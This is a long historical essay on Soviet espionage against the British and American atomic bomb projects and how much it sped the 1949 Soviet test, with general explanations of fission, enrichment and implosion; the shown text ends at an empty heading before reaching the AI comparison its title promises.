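# Soviet atomic espionage, the early nuclear arms race and what they suggest about AI

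## The two bomb projects and the Soviet spies

Between 1941 and 1949, Soviet intelligence collected reports, designs and data from people who worked on the British and American atomic bomb projects or handled their papers. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki four years earlier. The test ended the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which had begun in July 1945. Historians agree that the spying was extensive and helped the Soviet project, but they disagree about how much it sped up the first test.

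### Two routes to a bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron hits a heavy nucleus and splits it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of the neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain size, the critical mass, each fission sets off more than one other on average, and the reaction multiplies until the material blows itself apart within about a millionth of a second. A bomb designer has to keep the material below the critical mass until the chosen moment and then quickly bring it well above that point.

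Two materials, uranium-235 and plutonium, served this purpose in the 1940s. Both are called fissile materials, and both are obtained from natural uranium, but by quite different processes.

Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment, and it is hard because the two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by only about 1%. One method, gaseous diffusion, pumps a uranium gas through a series of thousands of porous barriers, each of which lets the lighter molecules through slightly faster. Once a country has enough highly enriched uranium, the weapon can be fairly simple. In the gun design, a charge fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another, and the two together exceed the critical mass. The Hiroshima bomb worked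 this way, and its designers were confident enough to skip a full test.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but nuclear reactors can make it. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium within a few days. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can then dissolve the fuel and separate out the plutonium, with no need for enrichment. However, reactor-made plutonium emits stray neutrons, which in a gun-type bomb would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully met, causing the bomb to fizzle. Designers instead used implosion, in which shaped explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it inward. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so at twice the density, a quarter of the material is enough. The explosives have to go off together and push evenly from every side, which made an implosion bomb much harder to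 design than a gun-type one.

Either route therefore involves finding uranium, making fissile material from it and designing the weapon, and these jobs differ greatly in size. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion, or about $30 billion in 2012 money, that the American bomb project spent up to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, took 63% of it. Hanford, the Washington State site that made the plutonium, took 21%. Raw materials, mostly uranium, took 5%. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory most people picture when they think of the project, designed the weapons and took 4%.

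This affects how much a thief could gain. A big project finishes only when its slowest part does, so a stolen weapon design brings the first test forward only if weapon design would otherwise have come last. If the plutonium is late, a finished design has to wait for it. Cost is only a rough guide to which part is slowest, since a cheap job can hold up an expensive one, but the American figures make it plausible that the plants were the bottleneck.

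The workforce was on the same scale. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, gives a peak of 125,310 employees in June 1944. Because turnover was high, at around a fifth of the Hanford construction force every month, he estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project before the end of the war, roughly one American in 250. He also cites estimates of about 600,000 people for the Soviet project, so the Soviet Union used a very large workforce to build its bomb even though it had stolen designs.

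The main dates are these:

- **December 1938:** Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, find barium in uranium that they have bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain that the uranium nucleus has split.
- **1941:** A British committee reports that a uranium bomb is feasible, and Soviet intelligence learns of it.
- **June 1942:** The US Army creates the Manhattan Engineer District. The fear behind it, as Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* recounts, was that Nazi Germany would get there first.
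- **Early 1943:** The Soviet Union sets up a small nuclear laboratory in Moscow under the physicist Igor Kurchatov.
- **16 July 1945:** The United States tests an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert, the Trinity test.
- **6 and 9 August 1945:** American aircraft drop the uranium bomb on Hiroshima and the plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Later that month Stalin turns the Soviet effort into a crash project.
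- **December 1946:** Kurchatov's team starts the first Soviet reactor.
- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan, 49 months after Trinity.

### Who the spies were and what they could see

Two Soviet services ran atomic spies, and they shared little with each other. One was the GRU, or military intelligence, and the other was the civilian service. The civilian service changed its name several times, so historians usually call it the KGB for convenience.

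The first important source was John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, a British minister who chaired a committee overseeing the British atomic work. The historian John Earl Haynes explains in a 2017 interview for the Nuclear Museum, *John Earl Haynes’s Interview*, that Cairncross had spied for Moscow since the mid-1930s and could read every atomic report that came to Hankey's office. This gave him policy papers and scientific summaries, but no material from a workshop.

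Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon offered what he knew to the GRU. At the end of 1943 he moved to New York with a British team to work on gaseous diffusion, and in August 1944 he joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion. After the war he returned to Britain to take a senior post in its atomic programme, and he went on spying. Alan Carr, a historian at the Los Alamos laboratory, stresses in *Oscar Seborer* (2020) how rare this career was. According to Carr, Fuchs helped to design the control system of the Oak Ridge diffusion plant and then became one of the few people who thoroughly understood implosion, so he knew both how to make fissile material and how to use it.

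Klaus Fuchs's rank at Los Alamos mattered as much as his talent. The laboratory let its scientific staff attend technical meetings across divisions, while everyone else was supposed to see only what their tasks required. Theodore Hall, the second physicist among the spies, also had this access, though he was very junior. He had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was working on the plutonium bomb at 19. While on leave in the autumn of 1944, he sought out Soviet intelligence and offered to spy.

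The Soviet spies David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer were soldiers in the Army's technical detachment. Greenglass was a machinist who made parts for implosion experiments, so he knew the shapes of the explosive charges and how the workshop cast them. The Soviets gained him by luck, because the Army happened to post him to Los Alamos and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, already ran a network of communist engineers for the KGB. Seborer, an electrical engineering student, worked on the circuit that fired all the detonators at once.

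How much Seborer gave away is still unsettled. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019), which first identified him publicly, quotes his go-between, a New York lawyer, as claiming that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". The *New York Times* later suggested that Seborer had probably known more than the other three. Carr rejects this, giving more weight to Seborer's postings than to the lawyer's boast, which I think is right.

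No document shows what Seborer passed on, so the best evidence is what his job gave him access to. That was one set of electronics, and nothing on enrichment, plutonium or the explosives themselves. He could have worked out the principle of implosion, but Fuchs and Hall had already given the Soviets that.

The last two spies worked away from Los Alamos, both for the GRU. Alan Nunn May was a British physicist in the Montreal Laboratory, the Canadian branch of the Allied project. According to the Nuclear Museum's biography of him, he handed over small samples of uranium-233 and uranium-235 and information about reactors, among other things. George Koval, an American who had hidden his Moscow engineering degree from the Army, monitored radiation safety, first at Oak Ridge and from June 1945 at a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. Safety work required access to the whole site, and according to the Nuclear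 Museum, Koval could go anywhere at Dayton, where chemists prepared the polonium for the device that starts the chain reaction in an implosion bomb. Haynes is wary of the details because so little has come out of the GRU's archives.

### How they came to light

The Army tapped telephones and opened letters at Los Alamos throughout the war, but this caught none of the spies there, as Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015). Surveillance worked better elsewhere. FBI agents watching a GRU officer saw him meet Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project in Chicago, and the Army promptly called up Hiskey's reserve commission and sent him to rural Canada. No trial followed because the FBI had relied on illegal eavesdropping, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. The failure at Los Alamos was partly a matter of priorities. Haynes told the Nuclear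 Museum that American counterintelligence worried first about the Germans, then the Japanese and Italians, and only after them the Soviet Union, an ally.

The first exposure came in September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that identified Nunn May. The security file on the case, held at the National Archives in London, records that Nunn May confessed but never said who had recruited him. He pleaded guilty in May 1946 and, according to Cambridge University Library, served less than seven years of a ten-year sentence.

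Venona, the US Army's project to read Soviet cables, exposed most of the other spies who were identified. Soviet clerks enciphered the cables by adding random digits from a one-time pad, whose pages the sender and recipient each use once and then destroy. Nobody can break such a cipher if the clerks follow this rule. But during the war the Soviet makers of the pads printed some 35,000 pages twice. When two messages use the same page, subtracting one from the other cancels the random digits, and codebreakers can start work on the underlying code. In December 1946 the cryptanalyst Meredith Gardner read a message that pointed to spying on the Manhattan Project. The Army eventually read, at least in part, 49% of the KGB cables from 1944 but only 1.5% of those from 1945.

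The cables described a scientist who had worked in New York and then at Los Alamos, and very few people fit that description. British interrogators confronted Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. His description of his courier led the FBI to Harry Gold, an American chemist. Gold denied everything until agents found a map of Santa Fe in his home. He then told them about an Army sergeant he had also visited in New Mexico. This led them to Greenglass, who named Julius Rosenberg. Gold could connect Fuchs to Greenglass only because the KGB, short of couriers, had sent him to meet two spies from the same laboratory on one trip. Fuchs and Greenglass each spent nearly a decade in prison. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were executed in the electric chair in 1953.

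Four of the seven never stood trial. Hall had a different courier, so Gold could not testify against him, and the government kept the Venona evidence secret until 1995. Seborer sailed for Europe in July 1951 and ended up in Moscow. The FBI first heard of his spying from an informant more than three years later, and the public learned of it in 2019. Koval had returned to the Soviet Union, and his name stayed secret until Vladimir Putin honoured him in November 2007, as Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* describes. Cairncross confessed to British investigators in 1964, but Britain never prosecuted him.

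### Two separate questions

The dispute is over how much earlier the first Soviet test came than it would have without espionage. Haynes thinks the time saved was substantial. He argues that Soviet physicists already had the theory, and that they learned from espionage which engineering methods worked, which let them avoid the Americans' dead ends. Wellerstein, answering a reader, doubts that anyone can easily put a number on the time saved, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the material and redid the work themselves, and because they had to solve most of the fissile-material problem on their own. The two views are closer than they look, because checking an answer is usually quicker than finding it, but the time saved brings the test forward only if it shortens the step that limits the whole project.

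By speeding up the Soviet bomb, the spies mainly gave Washington an earlier reason to enlarge its stockpile and develop the hydrogen bomb. American officials detected the Soviet test in September 1949, months before Fuchs confessed. A bomb built without stolen information would have left the same radioactive dust in the air, and they would very likely have reacted to it too, only later. If that test had come two years later, say, in 1951, they might have made different decisions, because the United States would already have had a larger stockpile.

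News of the spying could also affect American policy even if the spying saved the Soviets no time. Fuchs's confession would have frightened Washington just as badly if nobody in Moscow had read his reports. Whatever Koval and Seborer did for the Soviet bomb, no American decision of 1949 or 1950 can have been a reaction to their spying, because nobody in Washington knew about it. Fuchs's case is harder because he signed his confession on 27 January 1950, four days before President Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb. Separating the effect of that news from the effect of his help to the Soviets depends on who in Washington knew what, and on which day.

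## The British report of 1941 and Moscow's slow response

The first big Soviet theft was a British report. In 1940 Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, and Rudolf Peierls, a fellow refugee at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. The British government asked six physicists, under the code name MAUD, to check this. Their *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* (1941), delivered in July, recommended a bomb project of the highest priority, although they wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief".

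The MAUD Committee thought that about 25 pounds (11 kg) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. The bomb would be a gun design, which fires two pieces of uranium together. To enrich the uranium, the committee proposed a gaseous diffusion plant that would cost about £5 million and make a kilogram a day, enough for roughly three bombs a month. Imperial Chemical Industries, a large British manufacturer, estimated that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee allowed only a month or two for working out how to fire the pieces together, and this could be done while the plant was running, so it already expected fissile material to be the limiting step. It also admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, so a government would have to spend most of the money before it knew whether the bomb worked.

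The report soon reached three governments. Churchill decided in the late summer of 1941 to go ahead. American scientists, who had been working mostly on atomic power, also received it that summer. In October Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, briefed President Roosevelt, who told him to explore the idea. Bush also asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences to study critical mass and destructive power, partly to verify the British results, according to a US government history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. Cairncross had passed the report to Anatoly Gorsky, the senior Soviet intelligence officer in London, and it reached Moscow that October, but nobody there acted on it for almost a year.

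### Why nobody in Moscow acted

The historian David Holloway explains Moscow's slow response in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). In October 1941 the German army was closing in on Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in three years was no help to a government trying to hold its capital. The British and Americans calculated differently because they expected the war to last long enough for a bomb to matter.

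The other reason was that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who received the report, was suspicious of Cairncross and the other four members of the Cambridge Five spy ring because their information seemed too good. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) cites a letter in which one KGB officer later told a colleague that Beria suspected an enemy plot to draw the Soviet Union into enormous spending on work with no future.

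Beria was wrong to suspect that the report was fake, but his worry was reasonable. A fake report would have been an excellent way to waste Soviet resources, because no cheap experiment could have exposed it. He could have asked Soviet physicists to check the calculations, as Bush did with American physicists. The German advance is enough to explain the first winter's delay. Beria's distrust does more to explain why the project was still small in 1944, when the Red Army was winning.

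In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, wrote to Stalin that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear physics, which he correctly took as a sign of a secret project. Soviet intelligence also heard that year about German work on a bomb. Peierls, who reviewed Holloway's history of the Soviet project for The New York Review of Books in 1995, doubts that anyone can tell whether Flerov's letter alone made a difference. Holloway gives more weight to the news about Germany, which came by a different route from the material Beria distrusted.

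### The directive of September 1942

On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive drafted by Abram Ioffe, head of the Leningrad institute where many of the leading Soviet nuclear physicists had trained. Decree No. 2352 of the State Defense Committee (1942), Stalin's war cabinet, gave the Academy of Sciences until 1 April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The Academy was to set up a nuclear laboratory and separate enough uranium-235 for physics experiments by 1 March. Russia's Presidential Library lists a note from Beria to Stalin on the military uses of uranium dated 6 October, eight days after the directive and about a year after the British report arrived.

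Ioffe's directive called for two methods of enrichment, thermal diffusion and centrifuges. The MAUD Committee had considered both and rejected them in favour of gaseous diffusion, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains. Ioffe probably didn't know this. According to Peierls, Stalin's government consulted several scientists before the decision without telling them about the intelligence. If so, Soviet laboratories were starting on methods the British had already rejected, even though Moscow had the British comparison on file.

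Even these modest orders ran late. The Council of People's Commissars (1943) listed the failures in a progress report to Vyacheslav Molotov, the minister then responsible for the project. The thermal diffusion apparatus existed only as a design. The centrifuge drawings had reached the factory in mid-December instead of on 20 October, and the factory did not expect to finish the machine before March. There would be no uranium-235 to experiment with by the deadline. The project also lacked two lathes because the Academy had never sent in the order form.

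Ioffe declined to lead the work because of his age and suggested Igor Kurchatov or Abram Alikhanov. Alikhanov was the better-known physicist, but Kurchatov made a stronger impression on Stalin and Beria. Kurchatov had spent the start of the war protecting ships from magnetic mines, and he wasn't sure that he or anyone else should spend time on a bomb during an invasion. He took charge in late 1942, and the Academy formally founded his Laboratory No. 2 in April 1943.

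### What Kurchatov got from the intelligence

Kurchatov first saw the British report in October or November 1942. In Holloway's summary, Kurchatov wrote that it was clearly the work of very good physicists and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

This is a little surprising, because two of those colleagues had already reached nearly the same number. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had published papers in 1939 and 1940 on the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. In a further paper, which the German invasion kept them from publishing in 1941, they calculated a critical mass of 10 kg, compared with the 11 kg of bomb material in the British report. The figures were close partly because both calculations built on a paper that Peierls had published in a Cambridge journal. Soviet physicists had therefore used open literature to come close to the most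 famous number in the stolen report.

Accounts differ on how strong Soviet nuclear physics was more generally. In *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) say it matched the work of the best laboratories in the world. They point to Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak's discovery in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and to the Uranium Commission that the Academy set up that July to coordinate research, including work on enrichment. They also quote Petrzhak's later claim that, without the war, Soviet physicists might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942. All three work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, and Petrzhak's claim is hard to believe, because Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did not achieve a chain reaction until December 1942 and Kurchatov had nothing like the uranium they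 used. Peierls is more convincing. He thought Soviet nuclear physics was "not very strong" before the war, apart from Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery, because new results from the West arrived late and the experimenters could not keep up.

The British report added mostly engineering and confidence, since a committee with experiments and industrial estimates behind it was telling its own government that the plant could be built. In 1943 Kurchatov wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official on the project, that the intelligence had given him "very important guidelines" and allowed him to "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. He may have been referring to work such as choosing an enrichment method, because a laboratory needs months or years to survey the alternatives but someone can read the results in an afternoon. By the middle of the year he was also praising a collection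 of 237 documents on plutonium and enriched uranium.

Two things limited the value of this intelligence. First, the British were sometimes wrong. The MAUD Committee had dismissed plutonium, the material that both countries ended up testing first, so a reader who trusted the report completely would have been misled. Second, Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his staff where his ideas came from. He proposed promising lines of research in seminars, and his colleagues then did the work themselves. Some assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and many admired his intuition. The secrecy protected the source, but it also meant that the project saved less labour than it could have.

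### From a laboratory to an industry

For the rest of the war the work remained at laboratory scale, short of uranium and of the particle accelerators it needed for experiments. Laboratory No. 2 had 100 people in 1944, including support staff. On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria, contrasting the "colossal" development of the work abroad with a Soviet situation that was still "completely unsatisfactory", and asked him to organise an effort worthy of a great power. Beria took over the project from Molotov at the end of that year, and it began to move faster.

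The increase was small, however. In May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, Kurchatov and Beria asked for about 400 more people for the laboratory, again including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project had around 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer, which is about the size of the failed German project. The Manhattan Project employed more than a hundred times as many at its peak.

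Soviet leaders had plenty of information at this point. Agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July, and Stalin may have seen their report just before he left for the Potsdam conference. It is less clear whether he expected the Americans to use the bomb. According to *Carnegie Quarterly*'s account of Holloway's book, Fuchs reported a plan to use it on Japan. But Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of such a plan, and he thinks Hiroshima came as a shock.

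On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that expanded the project to an industrial scale. The State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee of nine, chaired by Beria, with only two scientists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. A new directorate under the Special Committee would run the laboratories, mines and factories. The directorate had its own line in the state budget, and no other body could interfere with its work or ask about it. The Special Committee had ten days to propose which existing institutes and factories it would take over. The decree also put Beria, who had doubted the first report, in charge of collecting all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs. According to Kurchatov's notes of 25 January 1946, Stalin was still pressing for work on "a Russian scale" without regard to cost.

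According to official Soviet figures, about 600,000 people worked on the atomic project in 1951. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and at least 100,000 more mined or searched for it inside the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked at the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium works combined. These figures overstate the workforce that built the first bomb because they date from two years after the first test, but the CIA estimated that the project had up to 460,000 workers in 1950.

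### Was there only one secret?

After the war, many American scientists argued that the bomb's only real secret was that it could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Wellerstein traces this argument to scientists resisting calls for more secrecy. They assumed that the aim of secrecy was a permanent American monopoly, and they pointed out that physicists in other countries could study the same laws of nature. The MAUD Committee had similarly warned in 1941 that its line of work would probably occur to "any capable physicist".

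The German case suggests that this was too simple. The British report never reached Germany, and in August 1945 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physist on the German project, at first refused to believe the BBC's news of Hiroshima. Hidden British microphones recorded that even after he accepted it, he was confused about how much fissile material a bomb needed. Historians disagree about why; some think he never really tried to find out, and one has argued that he knew and hid it. At the least, a capable physicist could work near the problem for years without settling so basic a quantity.

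The Soviet case poses a different problem for the argument. Moscow had the supposed secret almost four years before Hiroshima and did little with it. Stalin and Beria didn't believe it strongly enough to pay for a bomb until the destruction of Hiroshima gave them evidence that didn't depend on trusting spies or physicists. The scientists were therefore right that Hiroshima mattered enormously to the Soviet project, but Kurchatov already knew the information it revealed.

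In Wellerstein's reconstruction, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and others on his side replied that other countries could eventually build a bomb, but would have to reinvent many industrial techniques at great expense. They thought secrecy was worthwhile if it made a bomb more expensive and delayed it. This fits Groves's 1945 memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson, in which he wrote that America would be much safer if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. Such a lead is measured in years, so a country can lose part of it and still be ahead.

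Events after August 1945 support Groves on the difficulty. Kurchatov's first schedule had the bombs ready in 1947, and he finished two years late despite having detailed intelligence and almost anything he asked for. But the delay is evidence against Groves's other claim, that written secrets would save a rival a lot of time. The more the work depends on what engineers learn by building and running a plant, the less time a stolen document should save. Both claims can still be partly true if the stolen documents dealt with the step that was holding the project up.

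### The Smyth Report

The US Army also made some of the secrets public on purpose. In August 1945, within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), usually called the Smyth Report. The report has chapters on producing plutonium, on enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion and by electromagnets, and on the work on the bomb itself, so its readers learned which routes the Americans had taken. It corrected the stolen British report on two points, since the MAUD Committee had rejected both plutonium and the electromagnetic method.

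The Soviets made good use of it. Peierls says that it, along with the secret material, helped them choose between the possible methods. Military Review, a Russian website and not a strong source, reports that a Russian translation came out in 1946. Because the book was public, Kurchatov's staff could also read it and argue about it without learning anything about Soviet spies, which they could not do with stolen papers.

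This makes it harder to credit espionage with everything the Soviets knew about the American project. While the general outline was secret, Kurchatov's laboratory was too small to do much with it, although he started designing a reactor in 1943. By the time Stalin gave him the industrial resources he needed, the Smyth report had made the outline public. Spies could still provide details, especially about implosion, which the report had left out.

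## The plutonium bomb design passed on by Fuchs and Hall

Smyth told the public that the United States had made plutonium but left out implosion, the method that makes it explode. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had already passed on information about implosion to Soviet intelligence. Fuchs had also warned of a problem with plutonium that Soviet physicists could not measure, and the bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 used the American solution.

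### Why plutonium needs implosion

In a gun-type bomb, the two pieces can sustain a chain reaction roughly a thousandth of a second before they have come fully together. If a neutron starts the reaction during that time, the first release of energy pushes the pieces apart after only a little of the material has split. Uranium-235 gives off so few neutrons by itself that a designer can accept this risk.

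Plutonium from a reactor gives off far more neutrons than enriched uranium does. Bomb-makers want plutonium-239, but some of it absorbs another neutron in the reactor without splitting and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 nuclei split fairly often on their own, which is called spontaneous fission, and release neutrons when they do. Chemists cannot remove the plutonium-240 because it is the same element, and even a small share of it makes the reaction in a plutonium gun almost certain to start too early.

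The Americans found this out late. Los Alamos spent more than a year designing a plutonium gun based on tiny samples made in a particle accelerator, which contained almost no plutonium-240. In the spring of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè measured the first samples from the Oak Ridge reactor and found a much higher rate of spontaneous fission. By August, the month Fuchs arrived, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had dropped the plutonium gun and reorganised the laboratory around implosion.

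Implosion works because the explosives squeeze the plutonium past the critical point within millionths of a second, which leaves little time for a stray neutron to start the chain reaction too early. The outermost part of the bomb is a layer of explosive lenses. An explosion that starts at one point spreads outward, and several such explosions around the core would squeeze it unevenly. Each lens combines a faster and a slower explosive to reshape the wave, much as a glass lens bends light, so that the waves merge into one that moves inward from every side.

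The wave then reaches the tamper, a heavy metal shell. The tamper reflects escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, and its weight holds the core together for an instant longer, so that more of the material splits. The tamper surrounds the core, a ball of plutonium safely below the critical point at normal density. The initiator, a small device at the centre of the core, gives off a burst of neutrons when the wave crushes it, which starts the chain reaction at about the moment of greatest compression.

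As late as April 1945, the Americans were unsure how well implosion would work. Groves told Stimson that scientific difficulties had ended his hope of having an implosion bomb that spring. He expected such a bomb to explode with the force of 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT, compared with 8,000 to 20,000 tons for the gun-type uranium bomb. The implosion bomb tested at Trinity was several times more powerful than he had predicted.

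### What each of them handed over

Hall passed on information from Los Alamos before Fuchs did, although Fuchs had been spying since 1941. On leave in New York in October 1944, Hall gave a Soviet intelligence contact a report on the scientists at Los Alamos, the conditions there and the basic science of the bomb. He sent more over the following months, first through Saville Sax, a friend from Harvard, and then through Lona Cohen, an American courier. His material included a description of the implosion bomb and several ways of purifying plutonium. He knew the implosion work first-hand because he ran experiments on it.

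Fuchs gave the Soviets more information. In February 1945 he met his courier, Harry Gold, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and told him about the trouble with plutonium and about implosion. In June, in Santa Fe, he gave Gold a description and a sketch of the bomb the Americans were about to test. They met again in September, when, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Fuchs reported how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium and passed on ideas for better bombs. In October, Beria received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb.

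Soviet archives confirm much of this. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, used published Soviet documents to trace what intelligence arrived and what became of it. In December 1944 Moscow obtained a detailed account of Los Alamos measurements on uranium-235 and plutonium. In the first half of 1945 it received tables showing how many neutrons each fission releases and how readily fast neutrons split each material, which are needed to calculate a critical mass. Zhang also finds that Soviet scientists, who had been studying the gun method, first heard of implosion from these reports.

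Having two sources inside Los Alamos was useful in itself, because neither Fuchs nor Hall seems to have known about the other. If one had been lying, or working for the Americans, his account would probably have clashed with the other's. This partly answered the suspicion that had delayed the British report in 1941. But it could not protect against mistakes that the whole laboratory shared. Before the Trinity test, Soviet agents gave the expected yield as 5,000 tons. This matched the middle of the range that Groves had given Stimson, but the American estimate was wrong. Three months after the test, according to Zhang, Soviet intelligence put the yield at 10,000 tons, still less than half the real figure.

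### What was new to Moscow

Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the news about spontaneous fission in plutonium was "totally new" to the Soviets. They already knew about spontaneous fission, which Flerov and Petrzhak had discovered in uranium in 1940, and they knew that plutonium should work in a bomb. But physicists have to measure the rate of spontaneous fission in reactor-made plutonium, and the Soviets had no plutonium.

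Kurchatov's team would eventually have discovered the problem without Fuchs's warning. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, so they could have begun to notice it in 1947 at the earliest, and possibly not until the production reactor was running in 1948. Until then they might have worked on a plutonium gun, as Los Alamos had done, and then had to start again. The warning therefore gave them at least two years' notice. It is the clearest case in the stolen material of something they could not have worked out by calculation alone.

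The idea of implosion is harder to judge, because someone in the Soviet Union might have thought of it once the problem was known, though there is little sign that anyone had. Soviet physicists did little work on weapon design before the war, although their nuclear theory was good. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes how three physicists in Kharkov submitted a claim for a uranium bomb to the defence ministry in 1940. Khariton later concluded that their design had nothing to do with a real atomic bomb.

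### The cost of checking

Very few people saw any of this. Kurchatov kept it from most of his staff, as he had done with the British report, but shared some of it with Khariton, who became the bomb's chief designer.

Even Khariton could not simply build the bomb from the drawings. Late in life, he said in a newspaper interview, Higgins's *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that he had received detailed sketches in the summer of 1945, including a particularly helpful cross-section of the American bomb. But he did not have all the calculations behind them, so his group had to "do all the sums ourselves, to make sure it was not disinformation".

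The designers feared a trap, but they would have needed most of the calculations even if they had trusted Fuchs completely. A sketch shows the size and position of each part, but not why that size is right or how far a factory can depart from it. Soviet explosives and machine tools differed from American ones, so the designers had to know what would happen when a part came out slightly different.

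Kurchatov was just as careful with other sources. Late in 1945, Soviet intelligence questioned Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had advised Los Alamos. Kurchatov (1945), in *Kurchatov’s Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning*, wrote that Bohr had given a categorical answer about how the Americans obtained uranium-235, and that this satisfied Isaak Kikoin, the physicist in charge of gaseous diffusion. Kurchatov also thought Bohr's remark about how effectively a bomb uses its uranium was important, and he wanted a theoretical analysis of it before anyone relied on it.

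The checking had some benefits. It showed Kurchatov what was missing, and he asked the intelligence services for more detail. Zhang thinks these direct consultations saved effort because the officers knew what the scientists needed. By redoing the calculations, the scientists also learned how the bomb worked, knowledge they would have needed for any later design.

All this checking took a great deal of labour, but it probably delayed the first test very little, because the designers could do much of it while they waited for plutonium. Khariton arrived in April 1946 at Sarov, the small town east of Moscow where he set up the weapons laboratory. Zhang dates the end of preliminary testing to 1947 and significant progress on the drawings of the plutonium and uranium charges to early 1948. The first production reactor did not start until June 1948, and it then needed time to make enough plutonium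 for a bomb. This timetable also weakens the strongest claims about how much the stolen design helped, since a laboratory with three years to wait had time to make and correct some mistakes of its own.

By 1948 the designers depended less on the American drawings. That year Soviet intelligence obtained descriptions of several standard American bombs that used plutonium, uranium or both, with calculations of their efficiency and the chance that they would go off too early. The intelligence officers thought the material could greatly shorten the design work. Kurchatov praised it and agreed that his people should study it, but believed the design he was proposing was more efficient.

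### Why the first bomb was a copy

Khariton told Higgins that the Soviet physicists who saw the stolen material in 1945 argued at first over what to do with it. They were working on a bomb of their own and did not want to abandon it for an untested American design. That changed after the Trinity test and the two bombings of Japan. The implosion drawings were much more valuable in August 1945 than in June, because the design had now been shown to work and no Soviet design had.

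Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov also used the American design because they were under pressure to build the bomb quickly and it was the one they had information about. They had personal reasons to fear a failed test, too. "You can imagine what pleasures would have awaited us," Khariton told Higgins. A physicist in that position would reasonably accept a heavy bomb that works rather than risk failure with a more elegant design.

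Pyotr Kapitsa disagreed, complaining to Stalin in November 1945 that the project was just trying everything the Americans had done instead of finding its own way, and that the American way was "very long and expensive". He left the Special Committee soon afterwards. His objection was reasonable for the project as a whole, because repeating the American programme meant building several kinds of plant at once. It was weaker for the weapon itself, because the plutonium was the expensive part and a failed test would have wasted the first bomb's worth of it.

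Historians differ on why the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. Zhang attributes the choice partly to agents' reports that the American plutonium bomb was much more powerful than the uranium one for the same weight. Holloway thinks the Soviets would have built a gun-type uranium bomb first if they had had highly enriched uranium in time. His explanation fits better with a project whose top priority was speed. Agents may have convinced Kurchatov that plutonium was the better material, but problems with enrichment left him little choice for the first test.

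Sources also disagree about how closely the Soviet bomb copied the American one. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, describes it as an exact copy, made at Beria's insistence. Holloway thinks it probably wasn't exact, because reproducing every detail takes more work than building to the same general design. The Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 with a force equivalent to 22,000 tons of TNT, close to that of the Nagasaki bomb.

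### The Soviet design of 1951

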